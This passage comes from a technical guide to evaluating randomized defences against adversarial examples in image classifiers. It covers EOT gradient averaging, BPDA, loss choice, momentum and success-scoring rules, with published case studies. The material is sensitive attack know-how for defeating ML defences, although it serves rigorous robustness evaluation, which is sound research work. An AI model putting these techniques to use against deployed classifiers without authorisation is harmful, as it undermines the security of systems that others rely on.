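$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_{x'} L(f(t_j(x')), y).$$

On average, $\hat{g}$ equals the true gradient, and its random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Redrawing at every step keeps the perturbation from fitting a small set of draws. With 30 draws per step, an attack of 1,000 steps uses 30,000 draws, each in only one step.

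The idea came from work on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues tried to make adversarial examples that would still work when the viewpoint, lighting and camera noise changed. They 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to make an ImageNet classifier label it a rifle. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two. They also made adversarial versions of 1,000 flat images and tested each under 1,000 random rotations, rescalings and other changes. On average, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time.

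Attacking a defence differs from making the turtle in two ways. An attacker knows the distribution of the defence's randomness exactly, whereas the researchers had to approximate the distribution of real photographs. The researchers also measured distance after the transformation, because people see the rendered object. An evaluator has to measure the distance between the original and changed images, because that is the difference the budget limits.

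### When averaging gives the wrong gradient

Swapping the gradient and the average is not always valid. *PASOA* (2024), a paper on the design of experiments, gives the standard sufficient conditions: the function is differentiable for almost every draw, and some quantity with a finite average bounds its gradient. The sharp corners in ordinary networks usually don't invalidate the swap, because the loss is still continuous there, but jumps in the loss can.

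Suppose a defence adds a random number between -8 and 8 to a stored pixel value, then rounds the result to the nearest multiple of 16. Averaged over the random number, the output equals the original value, so its gradient is 1. But for any single draw, the output is a step function of the pixel value, and its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. An attacker who averages these gradients therefore gets 0 instead of 1, however many draws they take.

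The distribution must also not depend on the image. If the probability of a draw is $p(t \mid x')$, the product rule adds a term:

$$\nabla_{x'} \mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{x'} L + L \, \nabla_{x'} \log p(t \mid x')\big].$$

The added term is a score-function gradient, which *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) covers at length. It does not require a differentiable loss, but its estimates can be very noisy. A plain EOT attack omits this term. That is correct for resizing and padding, where the random size does not depend on the image, but not for a defence that uses neurons' activations to choose which ones to drop.

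### A negative average is not reliable success

Suppose a defence shifts each image left or right with equal probability, and a single number $d$ describes the attacker's change. The margin is $2 - 3d$ after a left shift and $1 + d$ after a right shift. At $d = 2$ the margins are -4 and 3, with a mean of -0.5. An attacker who looks only at the mean would record a success, but the classifier is still correct after every right shift, so a single prediction is wrong only half the time.

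The attacker could have achieved the same result with a much smaller $d$, because the left shift already fails just above $d = 0.67$. No value of $d$ defeats both shifts, since the right shift fails only when $d$ is below $-1$. If the defence instead averaged its logits over many draws before choosing a label, the mean margin would decide the outcome, and any $d$ above 1.5 would succeed. The attacker therefore needs to know how the defence turns its draws into a label.

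Real images can be changed in many more directions. If a change of $e$ in a second direction lowers both margins by $e$, then $d = 0.25$ and $e = 1.25$ bring both margins to zero. The L2 distance is about 1.27, nearly twice the 0.67 that fools the classifier half the time. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues also found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation.

### Input transforms, random networks and non-differentiable steps

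For a random input transform, the attacker makes $m$ copies of the current image, applies a separately sampled transform to each, runs them through the classifier and backpropagates the mean loss to the shared image. Resizing and padding are differentiable with respect to the pixels, so the attacker can backpropagate through them without approximation, even though the set of possible patterns is discrete.

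For random activations or weights, the attacker runs the same image through $m$ random versions of the network. The attacker needs to check that the code keeps this randomness on, because many libraries switch off dropout, which randomly drops neurons, in evaluation mode. If the defence draws its random weights once per batch, $m$ copies of an image in the same batch all give the same result, so the attacker has to run separate passes.

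Carlini and Wagner used a version of this attack in 2017 against a detector that runs an image through a dropout network many times and rejects it if the predictions vary too much. They sampled a set of networks and summed the Carlini-Wagner hinge loss over them. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, but the mean L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and grew fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10. They used the same set throughout the attack, which shows that a fixed set can work if it is large enough, though an attacker who redraws the networks doesn't have to guess that size.

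If a defence is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker combines EOT with BPDA and averages the approximate gradients over the draws. Athalye and colleagues used this against two ImageNet defences, one that drops random pixels and reconstructs them and one that rebuilds the image from patches of clean images. Targeted attacks succeeded 100% of the time, although the designers had called the attacker's ignorance of the random draw "particularly crucial".

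Averaging cannot correct the gradient if the approximation used in the backward pass is wrong on every draw. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) showed this in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* with BaRT, a defence that applies a random selection of image transformations in random order. BaRT's designers had trained a small network to approximate each transformation in the backward pass. Sitawarin and colleagues compared four sources of gradients on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, all with EOT and 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 16/255.

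| Gradient in the backward pass | Accuracy, full defence | Accuracy, differentiable transforms only |
|---|---|---|
| Trained stand-ins for most transforms | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every transform | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, trained stand-ins elsewhere | 25.2% | not applicable |
| Exact throughout | not available | 26.1% |

Using the trained stand-ins worked worse than ignoring the transformations. Each output pixel of a stand-in depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while a transformation such as cropping can move pixels much further. An attacker should use exact gradients wherever they exist and approximate only the remaining steps.

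A more recent defence, "ensemble everything everywhere", combines random noise at several resolutions with an unusual rule for merging the outputs of different layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that PGD left 54.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 32.6% when they made the examples on a copy that replaced the merging rule with a simple mean, and to 27.5% when they added EOT. More steps, more draws and a hinge loss then reduced it to 11.3%. Each figure comes from only 100 images, so the effect of EOT alone is uncertain, but the merging rule clearly hid much of the weakness.

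### The combined loop

For a smallest-change attack, EOT goes inside the Carlini-Wagner objective:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + \frac{c}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_{\text{hinge}}(t_j(x')).$$

The attack applies the hinge to each draw before averaging. Once a draw is fooled by the required $\kappa$, it stops contributing to the gradient, which then comes only from the remaining draws. In the shifting example, if $\kappa = 0$ and the attack can change only $d$, the averaged hinge is lowest at $d = 0.67$, whereas minimising the mean margin would keep moving the image further away.

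With restarts and the search over $c$, the full attack on one image is:

```
best = none
for each restart:
    start = original image the first time, a random nearby point later
    for each value of c:
        x' = start, with Adam's memory cleared
        for each iteration:
            draw t_1, ..., t_m afresh
            take one Adam step on distance + c * mean hinge
            if x' looks successful and is the closest in this run:
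                test x' on fresh draws
                if it passes, count this c as a success
                and save x' if it is closer than best
        lower c after a success, raise it after a failure
score best on another set of fresh draws
```

The attack always measures distance from the original image and uses Adam to update the tanh variables. The evaluator sets the pass mark for the fresh draws in advance, based on how the defence makes its decision.

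The last line guards against candidates that pass by luck. If the pass mark is ten wrong predictions out of ten, an image that fools the defence half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing. If the attack tested such an image after each of 9,000 iterations, about nine would pass by chance. A new set of draws, which played no part in choosing the winning image, gives an unbiased estimate of how often that image fools the defence.

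The cost is the product of the four loop sizes. Ten restarts, nine values of $c$, 1,000 iterations and 30 draws need

$$10 \times 9 \times 1{,}000 \times 30 = 2.7 \text{ million}$$

gradient evaluations per image, plus the forward passes for testing. On hardware that computes 10,000 gradients a second, that takes four and a half minutes per image, or 75 hours for 1,000 images. As with ordinary restarts, the evaluator can save much of this by running the full loop only on the images that still need it after a cheaper first pass.

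### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns but dismissed it as "computationally impossible" and said it might not converge. Their strongest attack on Inception-v3, a single gradient step on the 21 fixed patterns, reduced accuracy to 32.8%. Its adversarial examples transferred to the random defence better than the Carlini-Wagner examples, which were fitted more tightly to the fixed patterns.

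Athalye and colleagues sampled patterns instead of attacking all of them at once. Their EOT attack reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at an L-infinity budget of 0.031. Every targeted attack succeeded, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten predictions. Xie and colleagues had apparently used a slightly larger budget, 10 pixel levels out of 255, so larger changes do not explain the improvement.

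### Stochastic activation pruning

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) proposed SAP, a defence that needs no retraining. In each layer, SAP samples neurons with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the size of their activations. It sets the activations of unsampled neurons to zero and divides each remaining activation by its probability of being kept, which preserves the layer's average output.

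Dhillon and colleagues had already tested their defence with an iterative attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws per step. It left 76.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4 pixel levels, but it took only four steps. Adversarial examples made on the undefended network were more effective, leaving 50.8%. An attack that ignores the defence should not beat one that accounts for it, so this was a sign of gradient masking. The designers attributed the difference to the noise and computation involved in attacking the random network.

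Athalye and colleagues also used ten draws per step, but they took many more steps and fixed a numerical fault that made the gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. It stayed below 10% at the larger budget even when they counted an image as broken only if all ten predictions were wrong.

Those figures describe a faulty copy of the defence. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), one author from each side, reported in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the copy did not average SAP's outputs over several forward passes, as the defence requires. Carlini, who wrote the copy, had doubled the number of samples per layer to match the reported clean accuracy of about 83% without this step, so the defence dropped fewer neurons. The 2018 attack mostly failed on a correct version that averaged 100 passes. Targeted success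 stayed below 50% after more than 10,000 steps at 0.031, while examples made on the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time.

Because of that gap, Dhillon and Carlini used BPDA, keeping the pruning in the forward pass and removing it from the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 0.1%. SAP is therefore still broken, but by BPDA rather than by the plain averaged gradient.

The dependence of the pruning on the activations may explain part of this. Let $h$ be a positive activation divided by the layer's average, which stays fixed. In a wide layer with as many samples as neurons, its chance of surviving is about $q = 1 - e^{-h}$. The average output $q \times h/q$ is exactly $h$, with a slope of 1. If the attack differentiates $h/q$ for each draw and averages the results, it gets

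$$1 - \frac{h}{e^h - 1},$$

which is 0.42 for an average activation and 0.05 for one a tenth as large. Extra draws do not correct this error, because it comes from the missing score-function term. BPDA, which treats the pruning as the identity, gives the right slope of 1. In the faulty copy, with twice as many samples, the slope for an average activation would have been 0.69, so an averaged gradient would have been more useful there. The erratum does not test this explanation, and it applies only if the attack code differentiates through $q$.

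Dhillon and Carlini think the changed setting should have exposed the mistake in 2018, since a faithful copy would not have needed the change. They could trace the mistake only because both teams had published their code.

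## Choose the loss, the samples and the optimiser for a random defence

An averaged gradient from $m$ draws is still an estimate, and its error can slow an attack or make it stall. The size of the error depends on how much the gradients from single draws disagree. If $g$ is the gradient from one draw and $\mu$ is the mean over all possible draws, the gradient variance is $V = \mathbb{E}\|g - \mu\|_2^2$. For $m$ independent draws with average $\hat g$,

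$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g - \mu\|_2^2 = \frac{V}{m}.$$

*DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) also gives the relative error, $V/(m\|\mu\|_2^2)$. An attacker therefore needs more draws when individual gradients vary widely or their mean has a small norm.

### What noise does to a signed step

PGD with an L-infinity budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose that for one colour value the sign is right in 60% of draws. A step that uses one draw moves the value the right way 60% of the time, and a step that follows the majority of 25 draws does so about 85% of the time. (Averaging the gradients before taking the sign does slightly better, about 90%, if the noise is normally distributed.)

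The attacker could instead use the same 25 gradients for 25 separate steps. On average, 15 steps go the right way and 10 the wrong way, for a net gain of five steps, while a single averaged step can gain only one. Taking separate steps also averages the gradients, provided that each step is small enough for later ones to correct it.

With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, single-draw steps repeatedly move the value back from the edge, so its long-run average position is only 4.5. Steps of 0.5 raise that average to 7.0, and using the majority of 25 draws for each step raises it to 7.6 even with steps of 2. From the original value, the small single-draw steps need about 80 gradients to reach the edge and the majority steps need about 145, so averaging within each step doesn't necessarily take fewer gradients.

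Taking small steps does not correct every error caused by random gradients. Suppose a gradient entry is +1 in 70% of draws and -4 in the other 30%. Its mean is -0.5, so the attacker should lower the corresponding input value, but a step based on the sign of a single draw raises it 70% of the time. More iterations move it further in the wrong direction. The average of 25 draws has the right sign about 81% of the time.

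### Samples against iterations

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether published attacks had needed more than one random draw per step. They took five attacks from the evaluations by Athalye and colleagues and by Tramèr and colleagues, reduced the draws to one per step, and otherwise changed only the number and size of the steps.

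| Defence | Original steps × draws | Original success | Steps with one draw | Success with one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activations | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

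Four of the single-draw attacks also computed fewer gradients than the originals, and the fifth computed the same number. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of these defences have too little randomness to stop ordinary PGD, because its iterations already average over the draws. Against a defence that rotates the image by up to 90 degrees either way, ten steps with five draws and 50 steps with one both succeeded on every image when untargeted and on 99.0% when targeted.

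The row for discontinuous activations describes a defence that is not random. It keeps only the largest activations in a layer, and the attackers added noise to the image to smooth out the jumps. For activation pruning, Gao and colleagues reused the 2018 attack code, so that row probably describes the faulty copy of the defence. Averaging over iterations cannot explain the result for random resizing, because the step size of 0.1 was larger than the whole budget of 8/255 and each step largely overwrote the one before. The gradients there were probably similar enough across draws for one draw to be sufficient.

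Averaging gradients within each step did help against stronger noise. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to copies of an image, 500 in this case, and takes a majority vote over the predictions. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 0–1 pixel scale, a targeted attack that averaged ten draws in each of 100 steps succeeded on 40.3% of ImageNet images. An attack with one draw in each of 1,000 steps used the same number of gradients and succeeded on 34.8%. At a standard deviation of 0.25, the single-draw attack performed well if it ran for long enough.

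The 5.5-point gap may partly reflect the step sizes tested. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports the best result from four step sizes, the smallest being 0.5/255. It also shows that single-draw attacks do better with small steps and averaged attacks with larger ones, so a step below 0.5/255 might have helped the single-draw attack.

Gradient counts also do not show how much of the work can run in parallel. Ten draws in one step can run in parallel if they fit in memory, but ten successive steps cannot. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), an attack on image-purifying defences improved substantially when the number of draws rose from one to five. Ten draws added little and took much longer, because the extra draws could not run in parallel. *Stochastic Security* (2020) found that an attack was close to full strength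 at 15 to 20 draws, but such numbers do not carry over from one defence to another.

Gao and colleagues advise attackers to tune a standard attack before they try EOT. This is a sensible first test because a successful attack with one draw shows, with little computation, that the defence is vulnerable. If the single-draw attack fails, the evaluator still has to try averaging.

### Three quantities to average

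The attacker can average losses, probabilities or logits. With $z_j$ for the logits from draw $j$ and $\sigma$ for the softmax, the three objectives are

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j L(z_j, y), \qquad L\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \sigma(z_j),\, y\Big), \qquad L\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_j z_j,\, y\Big).$$

The first is the standard EOT objective. In the second, $L$ takes probabilities instead of logits. Athalye and colleagues wrote their version as the gradient of the classifier's expected output, which differs from the gradient of its expected loss. Yuezhang and Wei (2025) note in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that averaging and cross-entropy do not commute exactly.

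An objective's gradient estimate is unbiased if, on average, a few draws give the same gradient as infinitely many would.

| Objective | Unbiased with few draws? | Decision rule it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the cross-entropies | Yes | None exactly |
| Cross-entropy of the mean probabilities | No | Averaged probabilities |
| Cross-entropy of the mean logits | No | Averaged logits |
| Largest wrong logit minus true logit, from the mean logits | Yes, if the wrong class is fixed | Averaged logits |

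The bias comes from taking the logarithm of an average. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.9 on half the draws and 0.1 on the rest. The mean cross-entropy is 1.20, while the cross-entropy of the mean probability is 0.69. With one draw per step, the two objectives are identical. As $m$ grows, the average cross-entropy of the mean probability falls from 1.20 towards 0.69, so an attacker who uses few draws is partly optimising a different function. The logit difference is linear, so it avoids this bias if the wrong class is fixed in advance. Otherwise, the wrong class may differ between sets of draws, which can bring back some bias.

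The objectives also give different weights to the draws' gradients. In a network with two classes, the cross-entropy changes with the margin at a rate of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. The rate is 0.1 for a draw with $p = 0.9$ and 0.9 for one with $p = 0.1$, so the mean of the cross-entropies gives nine times as much weight to the second draw, which already fools the classifier. Averaging the probabilities makes the rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is the same for both draws. But if the first draw has $p = 0.999$, this objective gives the second about 90 times as much weight. The logit difference weights the two draws equally in both cases.

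Treating every draw equally is a drawback when the defence takes a majority vote, because one very negative margin can outweigh several positive ones. The combined loop's hinge, applied to each draw, suits a majority vote better.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Sitawarin and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of these choices. Their tests of the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) had already shown how much inexact gradients weaken an attack. One likely cause of the inexact gradients was the limited reach of the networks trained to stand in for the transformations, but training may also have found a poor fit. Each network had learned from untransformed images but received partly transformed ones during the attack, and because ten transformations were applied in a row, one bad approximation could spoil the whole gradient.

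To separate this problem from the noise, the team built a new defence of the same type using only differentiable transformations, including smooth versions of operations such as rounding. An automated search tuned the transformations for robustness. The final version for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, selects 14 of 18 transformation types for each draw, puts them in random order and applies each with its own probability. It averages the softmax probabilities over 20 draws and returns the top class.

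| Attack | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Imagenette, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Standard EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Improved attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

The improved attack gained only four points over standard EOT on CIFAR-10 but 64 on Imagenette. An adversarially trained network without any randomness kept 37.1% accuracy on Imagenette, so the random defence looks far better than that network under standard EOT but far worse under the improved attack.

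The improved attack uses the logit difference of the mean logits as its loss, along with momentum and the skip gradient method. This method modifies the gradient in residual networks, where each block adds its output to its input. It halves the gradient passing back through the blocks, so more of the total comes through the direct connections around them. Sitawarin and colleagues took the idea from work on making adversarial examples transfer between networks, because each draw of the defence behaves like a slightly different network.

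The next table gives accuracy on Imagenette before the attack adds momentum. Column headings show steps × draws.

| Objective | 50 × 10 | 200 × 10 | 800 × 10 | 200 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the cross-entropies (standard EOT) | 82.3% | 73.4% | 71.7% | 76.1% |
| Cross-entropy of the mean probabilities | 82.4% | 71.1% | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| Logit difference of the mean logits | 80.7% | 66.1% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
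| Logit difference with the skip gradient method | 80.1% | 63.8% | 51.7% | 59.6% |

The logit difference worked better as a loss than the cross-entropy of the mean probabilities, even though the defence classifies by mean probabilities. An objective that is easy to optimise can be more useful than one that matches the decision rule. Three other techniques for improving transfer did not help consistently: a different form of momentum, a backward pass that ignores the activation functions, and a fixed target class.

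Standard EOT barely improved between 200 and 800 steps, and 20 draws did no better than 10. The first row differs from the others in more than its loss. All the other attacks use the same transformation types and order for every draw within a step, and choose new ones at the next step. This change alone cut accuracy under standard EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%, below the 58.3% in the third row. The last three rows can be compared fairly with one another, but the table doesn't show how much of their advantage over the first row comes from the loss.

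Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the benefit of a fixed order to lower variance, which they measured on the signs of the gradients. Each sign is +1 or -1, so a variance of 1 would mean that both are equally likely. With a fixed order, the variance fell from 0.97 to 0.94. If all entries behave alike, the share of draws in which a sign is right rose from about 59% to 62%, so the 60% in the earlier example is realistic.

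One weakness of this explanation is that the lower figure describes only the spread among draws that share an order. Sharing an order cannot make their average a better estimate of the gradient over all orders, because the error due to the order no longer cancels within the step. It seems more likely that each step follows a clear gradient for one order and that successive steps average over the orders, much as in the single-draw attacks of Gao and colleagues.

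### Momentum for noisy gradients

Momentum averages over iterations explicitly. The attack keeps a running direction $v$ and updates it at each step:

$$v \leftarrow \beta v + \mathrm{sign}(\hat g), \qquad x' \leftarrow x' + \alpha v,$$

followed by the usual projection. The constant $\beta$ determines how quickly old gradients lose influence. With $\beta = 0.9$, the noise in $v$ falls by as much as it would in an equal average of 19 gradients, at no extra cost. In the 60% example, $v$ points the right way about 81% of the time. The disadvantage is that old gradients describe earlier images, so too much momentum keeps the attack moving in a direction that is no longer useful.

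The best momentum constant varied between settings, so Sitawarin and colleagues used AggMo (aggregated momentum), which keeps several running directions, each with its own constant, and moves along their average. They used six directions, but four or more worked about equally well.

Momentum (AggMo) made more difference than the loss and the gradient modification together. The attack with those two changes but no momentum left 51% accuracy on Imagenette. With AggMo but the original loss, accuracy fell to 23%, though more slowly. All three changes brought it to 6%. The full attack took more than 1,000 iterations to level off, so a 100-step test would have missed much of the weakness.

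Momentum also works with non-differentiable transformations. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) combined it with EOT to attack the original form of BaRT. On CIFAR-10, with ten transformations per draw, this attack reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 43.5%, while a momentum attack without repeated sampling and a version of APGD left it between 59% and 71%. The paper did not test EOT without momentum, so the experiment shows the value of the combination but does not isolate the effect of momentum.

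### Why AutoAttack stops too soon

AutoAttack did worse than standard EOT on both datasets, largely because each of its attacks normally stops working on an image after the first misclassification. This is fine for an ordinary classifier, which will give the same wrong label every time, but a random defence may classify the image correctly on the next try. If an image is misclassified on 10% of predictions, 22 checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one error. The attack then returns an image that the defence still classifies correctly nine times out of ten, instead of continuing to raise the expected loss.

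AutoAttack still left 77.3% accuracy on Imagenette when Sitawarin and colleagues used a more lenient count, which treated an image as broken after a single error at any point in the attack. AutoAttack's mode for random defences, which uses only two versions of APGD with 20 draws per step, did even worse than the standard mode. It left 88.6% accuracy when they tested the finished images on new predictions.

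Researchers still use this mode. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6% accuracy under it for a random defence on CIFAR-10, and 86.8% on clean images. The paper acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the 76.6% figure. The drop could be large, given the evidence from Imagenette.

### Defences that make gradients disagree

Some recent defences increase gradient variance on purpose. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) puts small filters in front of a classifier and trains them so that the gradients through different filters point in different directions. *Adversarial Robustness via Deformable Convolution with Stochasticity* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the randomness inside the network and analyses it using the angle between gradients. DIGN (Ye and colleagues) adds Gaussian noise to the image and inserts small trained units into an adversarially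 trained network.

Cosine similarity measures this disagreement. It is 1 for two gradients in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Ye and colleagues compared the gradients from 32 noise draws on each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. The average cosine was 0.43 with noise alone and about 0.001 with DIGN. If the gradients have similar lengths and an average pairwise cosine of $\rho$, the average of $m$ draws has a cosine with the true mean gradient of roughly

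$$\sqrt{\frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho}}.$$

Five draws give 0.89 for noise alone, but 30 draws give only about 0.17 for DIGN, which needs about 1,000 to reach 0.7. Ye and colleagues tried at most 30 draws when they compared sample sizes, using 20 steps of PGD. Without the blurring filter that completes the defence, accuracy fell from 74.9% with five draws to 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30, so the attack was still improving at 30 draws.

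With the filter, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.7%, which Ye and colleagues regard as greater stability. Two cruder attacks left accuracy lower. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 75.7%, and an attack that switched off the noise and treated the filter as the identity left 75.8%. An attack with exact gradients should normally be stronger than either, so this suggests that the averaged gradient was too noisy to be useful. None of the gradient attacks took more than 100 steps.

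Disagreement between the gradients of different draws can also give real protection. To first order, one L-infinity perturbation can raise the expected loss by at most $\epsilon\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|_1$. Choosing a new perturbation for each draw could raise it by $\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|g\|_1$, which is larger when the gradients disagree. If four gradients have equal length and are at right angles, one shared L2 perturbation raises each loss half as fast as a perturbation made for that draw alone, so the attacker would need about twice the budget. If an attack uses too few draws, an evaluator cannot distinguish this protection from the attack's sampling error.

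When a defence has only a few possible random draws, the attacker can compute the gradient for every draw instead of sampling. The main version of DRIFT has four filters, so if the choice of filter is its only randomness, four gradients per step give the exact average.

### Reusing the same draws

Research on optimisation offers another way to reduce noise. Methods of the SARAH type update a running gradient estimate by comparing two successive images on the same draw $t$:

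$$v_i = v_{i-1} + \nabla L(f(t(x_i)), y) - \nabla L(f(t(x_{i-1})), y).$$

If both gradients are computed with the same random seed, the noise they share cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A white-box attacker can do this because they control the seed in their own copy of the defence. They need an accurate gradient estimate from many draws to start, and a new one from time to time to stop errors from building up.

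So far, the evidence for using these methods in attacks comes from ordinary networks, not random defences. *New Insight of Variance reduce in Zero-Order Hard-Thresholding* (2026) tested optimisers that estimate gradients from the classifier's outputs. A SARAH-type method had the highest success rate, fooling the classifier on seven of ten CIFAR-10 airplane images. In *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025), variance-reduced methods also beat a plain one at finding a single perturbation that fools an MNIST classifier on many images. The cancellation works only if the gradient for a given draw changes little between steps, which may not hold for networks such as DIGN. Momentum has better evidence and is easier to implement, so it is the better choice to try first.

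### Setting up the attack

An evaluator can combine these results as follows, using about 100 images and testing every attack on new random draws with the defence's own decision rule.

1. Run PGD with one draw per step, several step sizes and no early stopping. If it breaks nearly every image, averaging is unnecessary.
2. Measure agreement. On about 20 of the images, compute gradients for 32 independent draws and average the cosine over all pairs to get $\rho$. Do this at the original image and again partway through an attack, because agreement may change. Comparing each gradient with a mean that includes it gives too high a figure: ten unrelated gradients of equal length have a cosine of 0.32 with their own mean.
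3. Start with $m$ near $(1-\rho)/\rho$, where the noise in the average is about as large as the signal. This is one or two draws for $\rho = 0.43$, 19 for $\rho = 0.05$ and about 1,000 for $\rho = 0.001$.
4. Compare the mean of the losses with the logit difference of the mean logits. Add a hinge on each draw if the defence uses one prediction or a majority vote.
5. With the number of steps fixed, double $m$ until the success rate stops rising. Tune the step size again each time, since a less noisy gradient allows larger steps.
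6. Keep that $m$, add momentum, and double the number of steps until the success rate levels off, even if this takes thousands of steps.
7. Compare the result with a single-draw attack that also uses momentum and computes the same total number of gradients. Keep whichever is stronger and run it on the full test set.

If the required $m$ takes more compute than is available, the evaluator should report $\rho$, the number of draws and the number of steps alongside the accuracy. Readers can then see how noisy the gradients were and judge how far to trust the result.

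## Score a random defence and test whether its randomness helps

A random defence may mislabel a saved image on one try and label it correctly on the next, so it has no fixed set of adversarial examples. The evaluator must decide how many predictions to make on each image and how many errors count as a success. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) defines success as a rate over the attacker's submissions, which becomes the ordinary attack success rate if the classifier is deterministic.

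### Five rules for counting success

Let $q$ be the probability that the defence mislabels a saved image on one fresh draw.

| Rule | Chance that the image counts as a success | Threat it represents |
|---|---|---|
| One fresh prediction is wrong | $q$ | One attempt against a system that classifies each image once |
| The average over many draws is wrong | Near 0 or 1, depending on the mean scores | A system that averages its outputs |
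| The majority vote over many draws is wrong | Near 0 or 1, depending on the most common label | A system that takes a vote |
| Ten predictions out of ten are wrong | $q^{10}$ | An attacker who needs the image to work nearly every time |
| At least one of $N$ predictions is wrong | $1-(1-q)^N$ | An attacker who can submit the same image $N$ times |

Suppose an attack on a two-class problem returns four images, which the defence mislabels on 5%, 30%, 60% and 95% of draws.

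| Error rate on one draw | One prediction | Vote over 101 draws | Ten out of ten | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 0.6% | 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| **Attack success rate** | **47.5%** | **49.5%** | **15.1%** | **84.3%** |

The same four images give a success rate of 15% or 84% depending on the scoring rule, so a success rate on a random defence means little unless the paper states the rule. Athalye and colleagues used the ten-out-of-ten rule for one of their results on stochastic activation pruning. This was a cautious choice because they were claiming to have broken the defence, and the rule lowers the measured success rate. If a defender used the same rule, it would make the defence look stronger than it is, because an image that fools it 95% of the time would count as robust in about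 two evaluations out of five.

Averaging is missing from the second table because it depends on the size of the margins as well as their signs. An image with a margin of -1 on 60% of draws and 3 on the rest has a mean margin of 0.6. A defence that averages logits labels it correctly, while a majority vote gets it wrong. With more than two classes, a vote can also be right when most single predictions are wrong, for example if the true class gets 40% of the draws and two wrong classes get 30% each.

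The main score should use the deployed system's decision rule, on fresh draws. If attackers can retry, the evaluator should also report the last rule, with $N$ taken from the threat model.

### Repeated checks create false successes

For an ordinary classifier, an image is broken if any restart breaks it. Applied carelessly to a random defence, that rule counts luck as success. Take an image that the defence labels correctly on 95% of draws whatever the attacker does. If the evaluator runs 50 restarts and checks each result once, the chance of seeing at least one error is

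$$1 - 0.95^{50} = 0.92.$$

The evaluation then counts the image as broken, although the saved image fools the defence only 5% of the time. On a test set of such images, a defence that gets 95% of predictions right would have a measured robust accuracy of about 8%.

This undermines a guarantee that holds for deterministic classifiers, where a weak attack can overstate robust accuracy but never understate it. The 92% would be a fair success rate for an attacker with 50 submissions, but it is wrong for a single submission. The number of restarts is also a poor stand-in for the number of tries a real attacker gets.

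One remedy, as in the combined EOT loop, is to save a single candidate for each image and rescore it on fresh draws. Suppose the evaluator tests each of the 50 restarts above on 20 draws and keeps the one with the most errors. That restart will typically have three or four errors, an apparent failure rate of 15% to 20%, but the rate will fall back to about 5% when it is rescored on new draws.

The other remedy is to keep the noise constant. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, add random noise to one layer of an adversarially trained network and take a majority vote over 100 draws. They point out that the network will eventually misclassify even an unmodified image if it is tested on it often enough. They therefore used one fixed set of noise vectors throughout each series of attacks on an image. On CIFAR-10,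 accuracy was 54.61% with one PGD start and 54.57% with ten, so the restarts produced no artificial drop.

Fixing the noise makes every check repeatable, but it also creates a different classifier. If the attack uses the same noise vectors, it may find images that the classifier mislabels only with those vectors, so the final images still need testing with newly drawn noise.

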